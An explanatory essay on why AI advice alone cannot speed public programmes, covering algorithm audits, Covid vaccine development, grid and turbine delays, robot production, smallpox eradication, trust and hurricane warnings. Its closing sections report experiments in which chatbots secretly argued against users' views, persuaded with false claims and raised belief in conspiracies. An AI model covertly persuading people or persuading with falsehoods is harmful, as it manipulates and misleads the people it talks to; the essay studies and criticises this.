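AI can make a small inspection agency much more effective by helping it choose which sites to visit. Suppose an agency can make 500 visits a year, and one in ten workplaces is breaking the rules. Inspectors who choose at random will find 50 violations. If AI uses company records, complaints and satellite images to pick sites, and 80% of those sites are in violation, the same inspectors will find 400, eight times as many. But if AI has flagged 5,000 sites, the agency will need ten years to visit them all. And if half of the 400 companies contest their fines and the court can hear 100 cases a year, the backlog will grow by 100 every year.

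An inspector also needs access to the system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who work with Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, describe two attempts to examine government systems. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that matches people's records in the Indian state of Telangana, but could not get access. In Buenos Aires, campaigners went to court over a facial recognition system that the city could legally use only to look for fugitives. The court ordered a technical examination, which found searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the system was declared unconstitutional in 2022. A more capable AI auditor would still have lacked access in Telangana and needed a court order in Buenos Aires.

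Even an audit with full access may change nothing. In 2019 and 2020 Eticas examined a Latin American government's system for predicting which children were at risk. The system scored 3.9 million children, and its developers advertised a statistical score of 0.94 out of 1. But it missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its training data included nobody that age. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. The auditors don't know whether anyone acted on their advice, and they assume the system is still running.

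Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of working AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe state capacity as the hardest constraint they encounter, and give the example of a system in Rwanda that detects landslides. Even if its predictions are good, somebody has to get the warning to a village and help people leave.

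But they also argue that the shortage of audits is at root a funding problem, because auditors and regulators appear once somebody pays for them. The two claims are compatible. Capacity is the limit in the short run, because a government can't hire trained inspectors in the week it needs them, but past budgets largely determine that capacity. Brazil plans to spend about $4.25 billion on AI by 2028, with less than 0.5% of that, or at most about $21 million, going to oversight. Eticas would benefit if funders paid for more audits, but its own audits were small and cheap, which supports the view that auditing is affordable. The caseworkers and rescue teams who have to act on the findings would cost far more.

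Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and charities to require published, independent audits as a condition of funding. The editors of leading medical journals set a similar condition in 2005, when they stopped accepting clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Registrations on the main US database tripled within two years. Among large publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting a benefit fell from 57% before registration became compulsory to 8% afterwards, which suggests that researchers had been choosing which results to emphasise. The editors could enforce their rule without inspectors or courts because researchers wanted to publish in their journals. An oil company that sells its own gas doesn't need a grant or a publication, so a government that wants it to repair a leak still has to send an inspector and be ready to go to court.

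## Building the physical parts

A court can order a company to repair a leak, but someone still has to make and fit the valve. Many public remedies depend on this physical work, and several delays can hold it up. A company that wants to build a gas power station needs permits, including environmental ones, and the grid operator's agreement to connect. It has to order turbines and transformers (machines that raise or lower voltage) from factories with long waiting lists, and find welders and electricians before it can finish construction. A vaccine maker also needs permission, parts, staff and a factory, and it has to wait for people's bodies to respond to the vaccine.

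### Eleven months to a Covid vaccine

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Two days later, the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of a vaccine. The US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
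|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11 January to 13 January | 2 |
| Making the first batch, testing it and getting permission for a human trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Early human trials and preparing the large one | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| The large trial, up to Moderna's application | 27 July to 30 November | 126 |
| FDA review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |

Design took two of the 342 days, or about 0.6%. By Amdahl's law, an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have made the whole process 1.006 times as fast, and the FDA would have authorised the vaccine on 16 December. If AI had also eliminated the FDA's review, it would have saved 20 days in total, or about 6%.

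This calculation counts only from January 2020, so it understates how long the design work took. Scientists had already spent years studying related coronaviruses and had worked out how to hold their spike protein in the right shape. Moderna had spent about a decade on vaccines and drugs made from messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. AI could have shortened that earlier research, and it would help much more against a virus that nobody had studied.

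The large trial was harder to speed up. Each of its 30,000 volunteers was to receive two injections four weeks apart, and the FDA wanted about two months of safety data after the second. That adds up to about 88 days for a typical volunteer, or 70% of the trial stage. The researchers also had to wait for volunteers to catch Covid in their ordinary lives, though a surge of infections that autumn shortened the wait. By mid-November, 95 volunteers had caught it, of whom 90 had received a placebo and five the vaccine.

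Some scientists at the time recommended deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, and an AI adviser might have done the same. This could have saved weeks. But such trials normally use healthy young people, so they would have shown little about how well the vaccine protected older people, who were in most danger.

### Operation Warp Speed

Developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2020). Moderna and the other early vaccine makers cut this to about a year, largely because of how they and the government organised and paid for the later stages. The US health and defence departments announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 and backed six vaccines, choosing several technologies in case one failed.

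The biggest change was the order of the work. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how companies combined phases of human trials or ran them at the same time, and how some carried out animal studies alongside human trials. Companies also started large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Every company still collected safety and antibody data from a small group of people before starting a large trial.

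Manufacturing early is at-risk spending, and a simple calculation shows when it is worth the money. Suppose a factory costs *C* and the vaccine has a probability *p* of working. If building the factory early brings doses *t* months sooner, and each month is worth *B*, then building early pays when

*p* × *t* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

The left side is the expected benefit of earlier doses, and the right side is the expected waste. With a $1 billion factory, a 50% chance of success and six months to gain, building early pays if each month gained is worth more than $167 million. With a 10% chance of success, it pays if each month is worth more than $1.5 billion. The CARES Act alone cost over $2 trillion, so ending the pandemic a month sooner was worth much more than $1.5 billion.

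The government also bought doses in advance. In July 2020 it agreed to pay Pfizer and its partner BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if the FDA allowed the vaccine and the companies delivered it. The companies bore the risk of failure but had a buyer if the vaccine succeeded. The government took on much more of the risk with Moderna by paying for development and trials as well as doses.

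By the end of 2020, the two departments had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines, less than 1% of the cost of the CARES Act. Some of it was wasted. The government had promised up to $1.2 billion to AstraZeneca and up to about $2.1 billion to Sanofi and GSK, but the United States never authorised either vaccine, although other countries used the AstraZeneca doses it gave away. An adviser that knew in May 2020 which vaccines would succeed could have saved much of this money, but less time, because the government was already funding those vaccines. Putting more money behind them might still have produced more doses early on.

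Bad manufacturing caused a different kind of waste, which even a perfect vaccine design would not have prevented. The government had reserved space at a Baltimore factory run by Emergent BioSolutions, which made vaccine for both Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca. In early 2021, workers there contaminated one company's vaccine with material from the other's. Congressional investigators reported in 2022 that quality failures at Emergent led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine.

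Even at-risk spending could not produce enough doses immediately. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March. One manufacturer waited four to 12 weeks for supplies that normally shipped within a week. Trained people were scarce too, and officials asked the military for 16 quality-control staff for two factories. The government used the Defense Production Act, in place since 1950, to give vaccine makers priority on 18 supply contracts. Giving some customers priority makes others wait longer. By the summer of 2021, doses were plentiful in the United States, and the main limit on vaccination was demand.

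### Waiting for electricity

A fast-changing economy needs more electricity for its factories and data centres, but in the United States a new power station may wait years for permission, a grid connection and equipment. The vaccine programme had a single buyer willing to pay for every stage at once, and this work does not.

The environmental review comes early. A 2023 law gives federal agencies two years to finish a full environmental impact statement and one year for a shorter assessment, but agencies can extend both deadlines, according to the White House Council on Environmental Quality. C3 News Magazine reports that the council found only 39% of the full statements completed since the law passed had met the two-year limit. Agencies started some of these before the limit existed, so they probably do better now than the figure suggests. The research group MINT Lab reports that the council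 also counted 153 missed deadlines for shorter assessments between June 2023 and June 2025. Agencies have historically written thousands of these assessments a year, so missed deadlines may be fairly unusual.

The wait for a grid connection is longer. The grid operator has to work out whether a new plant would overload any lines and, if so, who should pay to upgrade them. A typical plant completed in 2008 took 22 months from asking for a connection to selling power, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025). The wait had grown to 36 months by 2015 and 55 by 2024. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) puts the median at about 66 months for plants finished in 2025 and about 58 for those finished in the first half of 2026, so the wait may have started to shrink.

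Most plants that join the queue never get built. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of the laboratory's latest figures, only 13% of the capacity that developers asked to connect between 2000 and 2020 was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. More than 40% withdraw even after signing a connection agreement. When a plant drops out, the operator may have to redo its calculations for others, because they may no longer need the same upgrades or may have to pay a larger share.

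Buyers also wait years for gas turbines. GE Vernova, one of the three main makers, has contracts and reservations for 116 gigawatts of turbines, according to *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. GE Vernova now expects to have the capacity to make 20 gigawatts a year, and at that rate it would need almost six years to fill these contracts and reservations. It is already selling delivery slots for 2031. The wait at Siemens Energy is about three years.

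GE Vernova could raise its capacity to 30 gigawatts a year by 2030, but Jaffe cites an analyst who says this depends on firm future orders. Turbine makers have reason to be cautious because demand has collapsed before, notably in the early 2000s. Siemens Energy's executives now think high demand could last until 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). A government could reduce manufacturers' risk by promising to buy turbines, as governments did with vaccine doses. AI might improve demand forecasts, but a manufacturer deciding whether to build a factory would probably still prefer a signed contract.

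Transformers take years as well. In mid-2025, average waits in the United States were 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid, according to a Wood Mackenzie survey reported in Power Magazine. By May 2026, the wait for high-capacity units had reached as much as four years, according to PwC analysts cited in ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports would supply about 80% of America's power transformers in 2025, so the US government has limited control over how fast factories make them.

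A developer can overlap these waits, but doing so is risky. Suppose it needs three years to get a connection agreement and four to get a turbine. If it orders the turbine only after signing the agreement, the turbine arrives in year seven. If it orders on the first day, the turbine arrives in year four, but the developer may lose its deposit if the connection falls through. This is at-risk spending again, by a private company with much less money than the US government. If AI could produce the connection agreement instantly, a developer that waits for the agreement before ordering would get its turbine three years sooner, but one that orders on the first day would still wait four years.

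Solar farms and batteries avoid the wait for turbines, but they still need transformers and have to queue for a grid connection. They make up about three-quarters of the capacity now in that queue.

### How some data centres get built in months

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus, a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 AI chips. The company said this took 122 days. It saved construction time by moving into an empty factory. The local grid could not immediately supply enough power, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. It treated them as temporary equipment that did not need the usual air-pollution permits. Environmental groups disputed this, and the county granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the data centre had started work.

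Other builders use a grid connection that someone else has already waited for. Interconnection.fyi's *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More* describes a 260-megawatt AI data centre in Texas that shares a wind farm's connection. The state's regulator approved the arrangement on six conditions, including that the data centre cut its power use in grid emergencies. Utility Dive reports that developers in a hurry also favour smaller turbines derived from jet engines, since the large ones have the longest waits, but that GE Vernova's chief executive expects buyers to prefer the large ones in the 2030s because they are more economical.

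The campus planned for OpenAI in Ohio combines several of these methods. Its 800-megawatt first phase is due to start operating in 2028 and will rely mainly on the local utility's existing equipment. Federal agencies expect to finish their environmental review on 23 December 2026, about seven months after the first paperwork, because officials chose the shorter kind of assessment. But MINT Lab notes that this review covers one Army Corps of Engineers permit, separate from the air permit, the grid queue and approval of the 9.2-gigawatt gas plant planned for later phases. That plant alone would exceed all the gas capacity developers planned to add in the US in 2026, which was 6.3 gigawatts according to the EIA, the government's energy statistics agency.

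A public programme can copy some of this. A health ministry, for example, can put a laboratory in an empty warehouse and rent generators. But a city has to build a new water-treatment plant nearby, whereas a data centre's owner can search the whole country for a site with spare power. The number of wind farms with a grid connection to share is also limited. And buyers who pay to jump ahead delay other buyers. Jaffe quotes the head of Siemens Energy as saying that heavy demand from data centres had led many other turbine customers to put off their decisions.

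### What AI has saved so far

Grid studies seem well suited to AI, because they involve a lot of calculation and engineers repeat them whenever the list of proposed plants changes. Many grid operators are adopting AI and other software for this work, according to the American Public Power Association, and the US Energy Department announced $30 million in late 2024 to look for AI solutions (PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues*). The maker of SUGAR, a program that several regions use to automate the studies, claims "significant time savings" in an EnergyNow item (2026) but gives no figure.

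The queue figures indicate the most time AI could save. In 2025, the median wait was well over three years for a connection agreement and more than five years to start operating. Those medians cover different groups of plants, but together they suggest that roughly two years would remain even if AI eliminated the whole period before the agreement. AI won't eliminate all of that period, since much of it is spent waiting for application windows and for developers to decide whether to pay for the upgrades.

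Waiting times have improved recently, but operators changed their rules at the same time, so the improvement does not show that AI is working. Since a federal reform in 2023, operators have generally studied plants in groups instead of one by one, and charged developers more for holding a place in the queue. Interconnection.fyi credits the reform with getting weak projects to leave sooner. Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 40 months for those that withdrew in 2024.

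There is even less evidence on permits. The Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has developed PermitAI, a set of tools that search past environmental reviews and sort public comments. These should help officials find precedents and draft reviews faster. But the Ohio review also requires officials to consider the northern long-eared bat, and surveyors usually look for it in its summer habitat between mid-May and mid-August. If a developer discovers in September that it needs a survey, it may have to wait until the following May, no matter how quickly AI can write the report.

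### Trial and error, and robots that build

Fukuyama sees a more basic limit on what AI can do for physical work. He thinks no amount of superintelligence will ever simulate material objects well enough to replace trial and error. He says software spread so easily because companies mostly did not have to build new, untested devices. Companies that make physical products find it much harder to grow, though he grants that Tesla has grown very successfully.

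The Sanofi and GSK vaccine is an example of what he means. In December 2020 the companies reported that their early human trials produced a weak response in older people, because the doses contained too little of the active ingredient. They had to change the formula and test it again, which delayed the vaccine by several months.

But the claim is too strong as a general rule. Engineers already simulate car crashes and the airflow over wings, so they build fewer prototypes. Even an imperfect simulation saves time if it rules out enough bad designs. Researchers can also run trials in parallel, so an AI with a thousand automated laboratories might get through many rounds of failure in the time a human team takes for one. Trial and error also matters most for new designs. Engineers already know how to build transformers, for example, and American utilities are waiting years for them because there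 are too few factories.

Robots could in principle build those factories. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes how this might happen in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could increase physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots and factories, and the whole system could double about once a year with today's physical technology. Eventually, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

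The first stage may matter most for public programmes in the near future. An American electrician usually trains for four or five years, and an AI that watches through a camera and tells a beginner what to do next might make some of that training unnecessary. The tenfold increase is speculative. AI guidance can't make concrete set ten times faster, and in most places a licensed electrician would still have to be responsible for the wiring.

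Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates the speed of the second stage from US government tables that record what 402 industries buy from each other. He assumes that AI and robots can do all the work of production and that nobody invents new technology. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of its output, partly because extra factories would have no workers to run them. If the economy could manufacture its own workers, it could put its output into building more of itself and would double roughly every year. With construction delays, doubling would still take well under two years. If half the output went to people's needs, it would take 20 months.

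In reply to objections, Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people could move over from the other 19. Binder also argues that slow adoption would delay the growth by only a few years, and that regulation would slow it too, but factories would move to another state if one banned the robots.

The first reply is persuasive for welding or wiring, but extra people can't speed up a court appeal, just as extra money can't speed up a tariff vote. The tables also record what industries buy, and an industry can't buy more permits or places in the grid queue. New factories could avoid the queue by generating their own power, as xAI did, but they would need a great many turbines, or solar panels and batteries.

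Even on Binder's own figures, the explosion begins slowly, because almost none of the necessary robots exist. Electricity generation would take about four years to double after AI became able to do all human work, and another two to double again. That pace would be extraordinary for the economy but too slow for a government with two years' warning of a threat, unless the robots had already been built when the warning came.

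Robot production also starts from a low base. The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report by Denain and Rivière (2026) from the research group Epoch AI. Most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Factories installed far more robotic arms, about 570,000, mainly to make cars and electronics. Robots are improving quickly, but on building sites they still mostly do single repetitive jobs, such as lifting solar panels onto frames.

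Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027 and money was no obstacle. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. For comparison, construction in the United States alone employs about eight million people. The tightest limit is the supply of precision gearboxes for the robots' joints, which is currently enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Companies can build a new factory in six to nine months in China if money is no object, but usually need two years or more in the West.

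They assume that human workers run the factories, and they mostly set aside the possibility that robots will help build robots. Production could therefore grow faster than this once there are enough capable robots. Past emergencies show that production can also accelerate without AI. The United States was increasing fighter plane output by 25% a year before the Second World War raised demand, and then nearly tripled it each year. Synthetic rubber started from almost nothing and still took four years to become an industry, despite wartime urgency and huge government funding.

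Converting an existing factory is often quicker than building a new one. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles. A Western government that expects to need robots, transformers or vaccines at short notice could therefore save a year or more by keeping suitable factories in working order.

Binder's argument that the work would move elsewhere is a good reason to think that someone would build the robot factories. It applies less well to Fukuyama's city, because even if robots in another country made every pipe the city needs, someone would still have to lay them under the city's own streets.

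## Winning public cooperation

A city can lay a water pipe under every street and still supply nobody if households refuse to connect. Many public measures depend on what ordinary people do, and some achieve little until most people take part. Infectious disease is the clearest example, because each person's safety depends on everyone else. Suppose one patient infects *R* other people when nobody is immune. If a share *v* of the population is immune, the patient infects *R*(1 − *v*) people on average, and the outbreak shrinks once that number is below one, which happens when

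*v* > 1 − 1/*R*.

If each patient would infect three others in a population without immunity (an *R* of 3), two-thirds of people must be immune to stop the disease from spreading. That share rises to 83% when *R* is 6, and vaccinating only half the population would then leave each patient infecting three others.

People may not act because they have never heard of the measure, don't believe the officials who recommend it, can't afford it, or gain from refusing. A good AI adviser can help most with ignorance, since it can answer anyone's questions at almost no cost. Distrust is harder to address, because a person who doubts the ministry will probably doubt its chatbot too. A parent who would lose a day's wages by going to the clinic needs an evening appointment more than an explanation. People who sell water from lorries may oppose a new pipe because they already understand that it would reduce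 their income.

### Smallpox

Edward Jenner tested the first smallpox vaccine in 1796. Europe and North America eliminated the disease only in the 1940s, and no comprehensive world programme began until the 1960s, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Preventing Disease*. The World Health Organization intensified its campaign in 1967. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980, after two years of searching for further cases. The Center for Global Development puts the cost at about $300 million, two-thirds of it paid by the countries that still had smallpox.

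The smallpox eradication campaign began 171 years after the first vaccine and took ten years to reach the last endemic case. Poor technology explains some of the delay in starting. The older liquid vaccine had to be used within 48 hours, while the freeze-dried version that replaced it lasted a month.

In 1964 a WHO committee concluded that eradication would require vaccinating everybody, not just the 80% that experts had previously thought sufficient. *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox* (Lane, 2006) explains that the campaign succeeded with much lower coverage. In early 1967 William Foege, an American doctor running the work in eastern Nigeria, faced an epidemic before his vaccine had arrived. He asked missionaries and friends to use their small stocks on people who had been close to patients, and the outbreak soon ended. Shortly afterwards his team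 vaccinated 88% of the city of Abakaliki, but 33 people there still caught smallpox, most of them members of a church that rejected vaccination. The formula above assumes that immune people are spread evenly. When they are not, the disease can still spread easily within a group despite high average coverage.

Foege and his colleagues changed the strategy across West Africa in late 1968. Search teams took pictures of smallpox to markets and schools and asked whether anyone had seen a person who looked like that. They isolated each patient they found, traced and vaccinated the patient's contacts, and watched them for symptoms. They then vaccinated the contacts of those contacts, which often meant the whole village. Eastern Nigeria stopped transmission in five months, after vaccinating 750,000 of its 12 million people, or about 6%. Mali did it with barely 51% vaccinated. The whole region finished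 more than 18 months ahead of schedule.

The new plan needed far fewer people to cooperate, but it needed a great deal from each of them. Teams had to vaccinate every contact and find patients whose families were hiding them. West African families often had good reason to do this, because smallpox hospitals fed and nursed patients badly and many people regarded admission as a death sentence. WHO's official history, *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, adds that hospitals spread the disease so often that staff called them "smallpox transmission hospitals". Families were right to distrust the hospitals, and telling them more about smallpox would not have changed their minds. The programme let patients stay at home and vaccinated the relatives who cared for them.

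In India, health workers themselves often suppressed reports of cases. From 1973 the programme sent more than 120,000 people on village-by-village searches. After the first search, supervisors reported that they had covered 90% of villages, but independent teams found the true figure was less than half. After that, checkers visited 5% to 20% of places, and an area had to repeat its search if fewer than 85% of its villages had been covered. The programme also paid people who reported a case, and raised the reward from 25 rupees to 100 as cases became rare.

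Some teams used force. Indiana University Libraries' *Towards Eradication* mentions forced vaccinations in some areas and the ethical concerns they raised. In 1995, the historian Paul Greenough described how teams in India and Bangladesh surrounded villages at night, broke down doors and held people while they vaccinated them. He warned that this left resentment that could harm the next campaign. Force probably helped end some outbreaks sooner, but several African countries cleared the disease by searching, persuading and vaccinating around each case, so it is hard to argue that eradication in general required force.

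The British doctor C. W. Dixon ended a smallpox outbreak in Tripolitania, in what is now Libya, by vaccinating people in patients' tents first, and he published the result in 1948. The programme in West Africa adopted the same idea 20 years later. An adviser that noticed Dixon's paper and understood its importance might have saved a good deal of that time and spared health workers millions of vaccinations. But the strategy also suited smallpox unusually well. Patients had a rash that anyone could recognise, they spread little virus before they were visibly ill, and vaccination could still protect contacts within about three days of exposure. Covid often spreads before a patient has any symptoms, so no adviser could have found a plan for it that required so little of the public.

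### Covid vaccines and trust

*Trust in institutions affects vaccination campaign outcomes*, a comparison of 114 countries, found that the share of people fully vaccinated against Covid averaged 53% and ranged from 1.5% in Yemen to 92.2% in Chile. Much of that variation has little to do with cooperation, since Yemen was at war and poor countries in general had too few doses. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that vaccines had prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year. They also estimated that about 600,000 more people would have survived if every country had met WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of its population by the end of 2021.

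The United States is a better test of cooperation, because it had plenty of doses by the summer of 2021. KFF, an American health research organisation, estimated that completing a first course of vaccine would have prevented 234,000 of the Covid deaths there between June 2021 and March 2022. The vaccine was free, and almost everybody had heard of it. Companies had developed it in only 11 months, but people's refusal and hesitation later undid part of the benefit of that speed.

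Trust explains some of the difference between people who accepted the vaccine and people who did not. *The association between populist-aligned views and engagement with public health interventions*, a review, reports the results of a study by Spire and colleagues (2023) that followed 80,906 French adults. Among people who were undecided in November 2020, those who trusted the government throughout had about 1.7 times the odds of being vaccinated by July 2021 as those who distrusted it throughout. If half of the distrustful group got vaccinated, for example, about 63% of the trusting group would have done so. People who began to trust the government during those eight months were just as likely to get vaccinated as people who had trusted it all along. This is encouraging for a government that has little time, although some people may have come to trust the government because they had already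 decided to get vaccinated.

Studies comparing countries find that trust matters, but they differ on whom people need to trust. Jennings, Valgarðsson and colleagues (2023), in *Trust and vaccine hesitancy during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that trust in government strongly predicted hesitancy across 113 countries. In their closer analysis of seven countries, trust in health institutions and a tendency to believe in conspiracies had the most reliable effects. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, which covers 177 countries, estimates that raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level everywhere would have cut infections by 13%, and that doing the same for trust between ordinary people would have cut them by 40%. These figures assume that trust caused the difference, but trusting countries also differ from others in many other ways. Official ratings of pandemic preparedness did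 not predict infection rates.

### An extra day's warning of a hurricane

An AI that improves forecasts gives people more warning, which helps even if they respond no faster. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the company's model predicts hurricanes and other tropical cyclones three days ahead as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead. The company says that much progress would normally take about a decade.

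The extra day is useful because officials start evacuations three to five days before a storm arrives (Fortune, 2025). Fortune also reports that Google's model did best at three days or less in its first live test. Results Google DeepMind published in 2026 are more encouraging about longer range. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its model made smaller errors than the models it was compared with throughout a five-day forecast.

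New Orleans needs about 72 hours to organise a full evacuation, which includes reversing motorway lanes so that all traffic leads out of the city. Hurricane Ida reached Louisiana three days after it formed in August 2021, and the mayor said there was no time to order everyone out. If officials can now be as confident about a storm 72 hours before it arrives as they used to be at 48 hours, they can order a full evacuation in time. With a storm like Ida, though, they would still have to decide almost as soon as it formed.

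After officials order an evacuation, residents have to leave. When Hurricane Katrina approached in 2005, the mayor of New Orleans ordered everyone out less than 24 hours before it arrived. About 80% of the population left, but roughly 100,000 people stayed. More than a quarter of the city's households had no car, so many of those who stayed lacked transport rather than information. An extra day would have helped them only if the city had had buses and drivers ready. Leaving can also be dangerous. A few weeks later, more than two million people fled the Houston area before Hurricane Rita, many from places that were never at risk, and about 100 died in the evacuation. More accurate forecasts should help here too, by letting officials tell more people to stay at home.

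### Experiments on AI persuasion

If people hesitate because they distrust advice, AI might be able to change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of AI against skilled human persuaders. Nearly 7,000 people in Britain took part in almost 19,000 text conversations, without being told whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. In the experiments on political opinions, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders were well paid, and the best could win up to £1,000.

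| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after training with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI was more persuasive than the debaters mainly because it said more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. In a separate experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had chatted with the AI gave about 21p more than a comparison group, while those who had chatted with a professional fundraiser gave about 7p more.

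However, the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders on opinions, or of either the AI or the humans on a new decision to donate. An earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. This fading matters little when a government needs people to turn up next week, but it can't rely on a single conversation to keep them sorting their rubbish for ten years.

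Participants were also paid to pay attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life, giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The secret arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The secret arguments may have had little effect partly because users seldom raised the subject.

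Governments that want to argue openly still have to get people to listen. If one adult in 20 agrees to have the conversation, and it moves opinion among them by 21 points, opinion in the whole country moves by about one point. Simon (2026), a researcher at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that attention is the bottleneck. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is modest, given that AI makes the conversation itself almost free. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the large effects in experiments have not carried over to the real world at all. But campaigns have little reason to publish what works, so the lack of evidence supports this claim less than it seems to.

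AI can also help people persuade each other. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published an experiment with more than 5,000 people in Britain, who discussed political questions in small groups. Each member wrote an opinion. One AI model drafted several joint statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and the group saw the draft with the widest predicted support. Members then criticised it and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards. A city could use such a system to work out quickly which streets to dig up first and how to compensate the shopkeepers. But the volunteers had little to lose by agreeing, and a statement that six residents accept does not bind the thousands outside the group.

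### From opinions to actions

A public programme needs people to act, and changing their opinions is a poor guide to whether they will. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask nearly 15,000 British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But giving people facts about the issue, the most effective way to change their opinions, was the least effective way to get signatures. The AI changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, but got signatures mainly from people who already did.

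Two trials fit this pattern. Both tested chatbots that encourage parents to vaccinate their children against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain, most of whom had not planned to vaccinate. Chatting for at least three minutes made parents more willing to vaccinate, but official leaflets worked at least as well. After 45 days the chatbot's effect had gone, and neither the chatbot nor the leaflets had led more parents to report vaccinating their child.

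Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, had more success with 2,671 parents of girls in Shanghai and Anhui province. Over two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group got their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of parents who received only the usual information. Most of them had only booked. The chatbot did not make parents measurably more willing to vaccinate, but over 70% were already willing. It seems to have helped willing parents act, which the North American and British chatbot could hardly do for parents who were not willing.

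Even in China, about nine out of ten willing parents had not booked after two weeks. Some may have needed longer. But most families there pay for the vaccine themselves, at $48 a dose for the domestic version and $183 for the imported one, and a chatbot can't lower the price. A health ministry that paid for the vaccine would remove that obstacle for every family, including those who never use the chatbot.

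### Is this manipulation?

Some people object that a government manipulates its citizens when it uses AI to talk them into compliance. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to avoid that examination. By that standard, a chatbot that hides its purpose is manipulative even if everything it says is true. A government whose advice is correct has no need to hide the chatbot's purpose, and evidence from Velez and colleagues suggests it would gain very little by doing so.

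Open persuasion is a harder case, because someone who receives 37 claims in a quarter of an hour is free to examine them but can't do so in practice. Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and that participants could hardly tell which were which. In experiments with nearly 4,000 Americans, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026) found that AI could increase belief in a conspiracy theory as well as reduce it. So being persuaded by an AI is not evidence that the AI is right, and opponents of a good policy can use the same tools.

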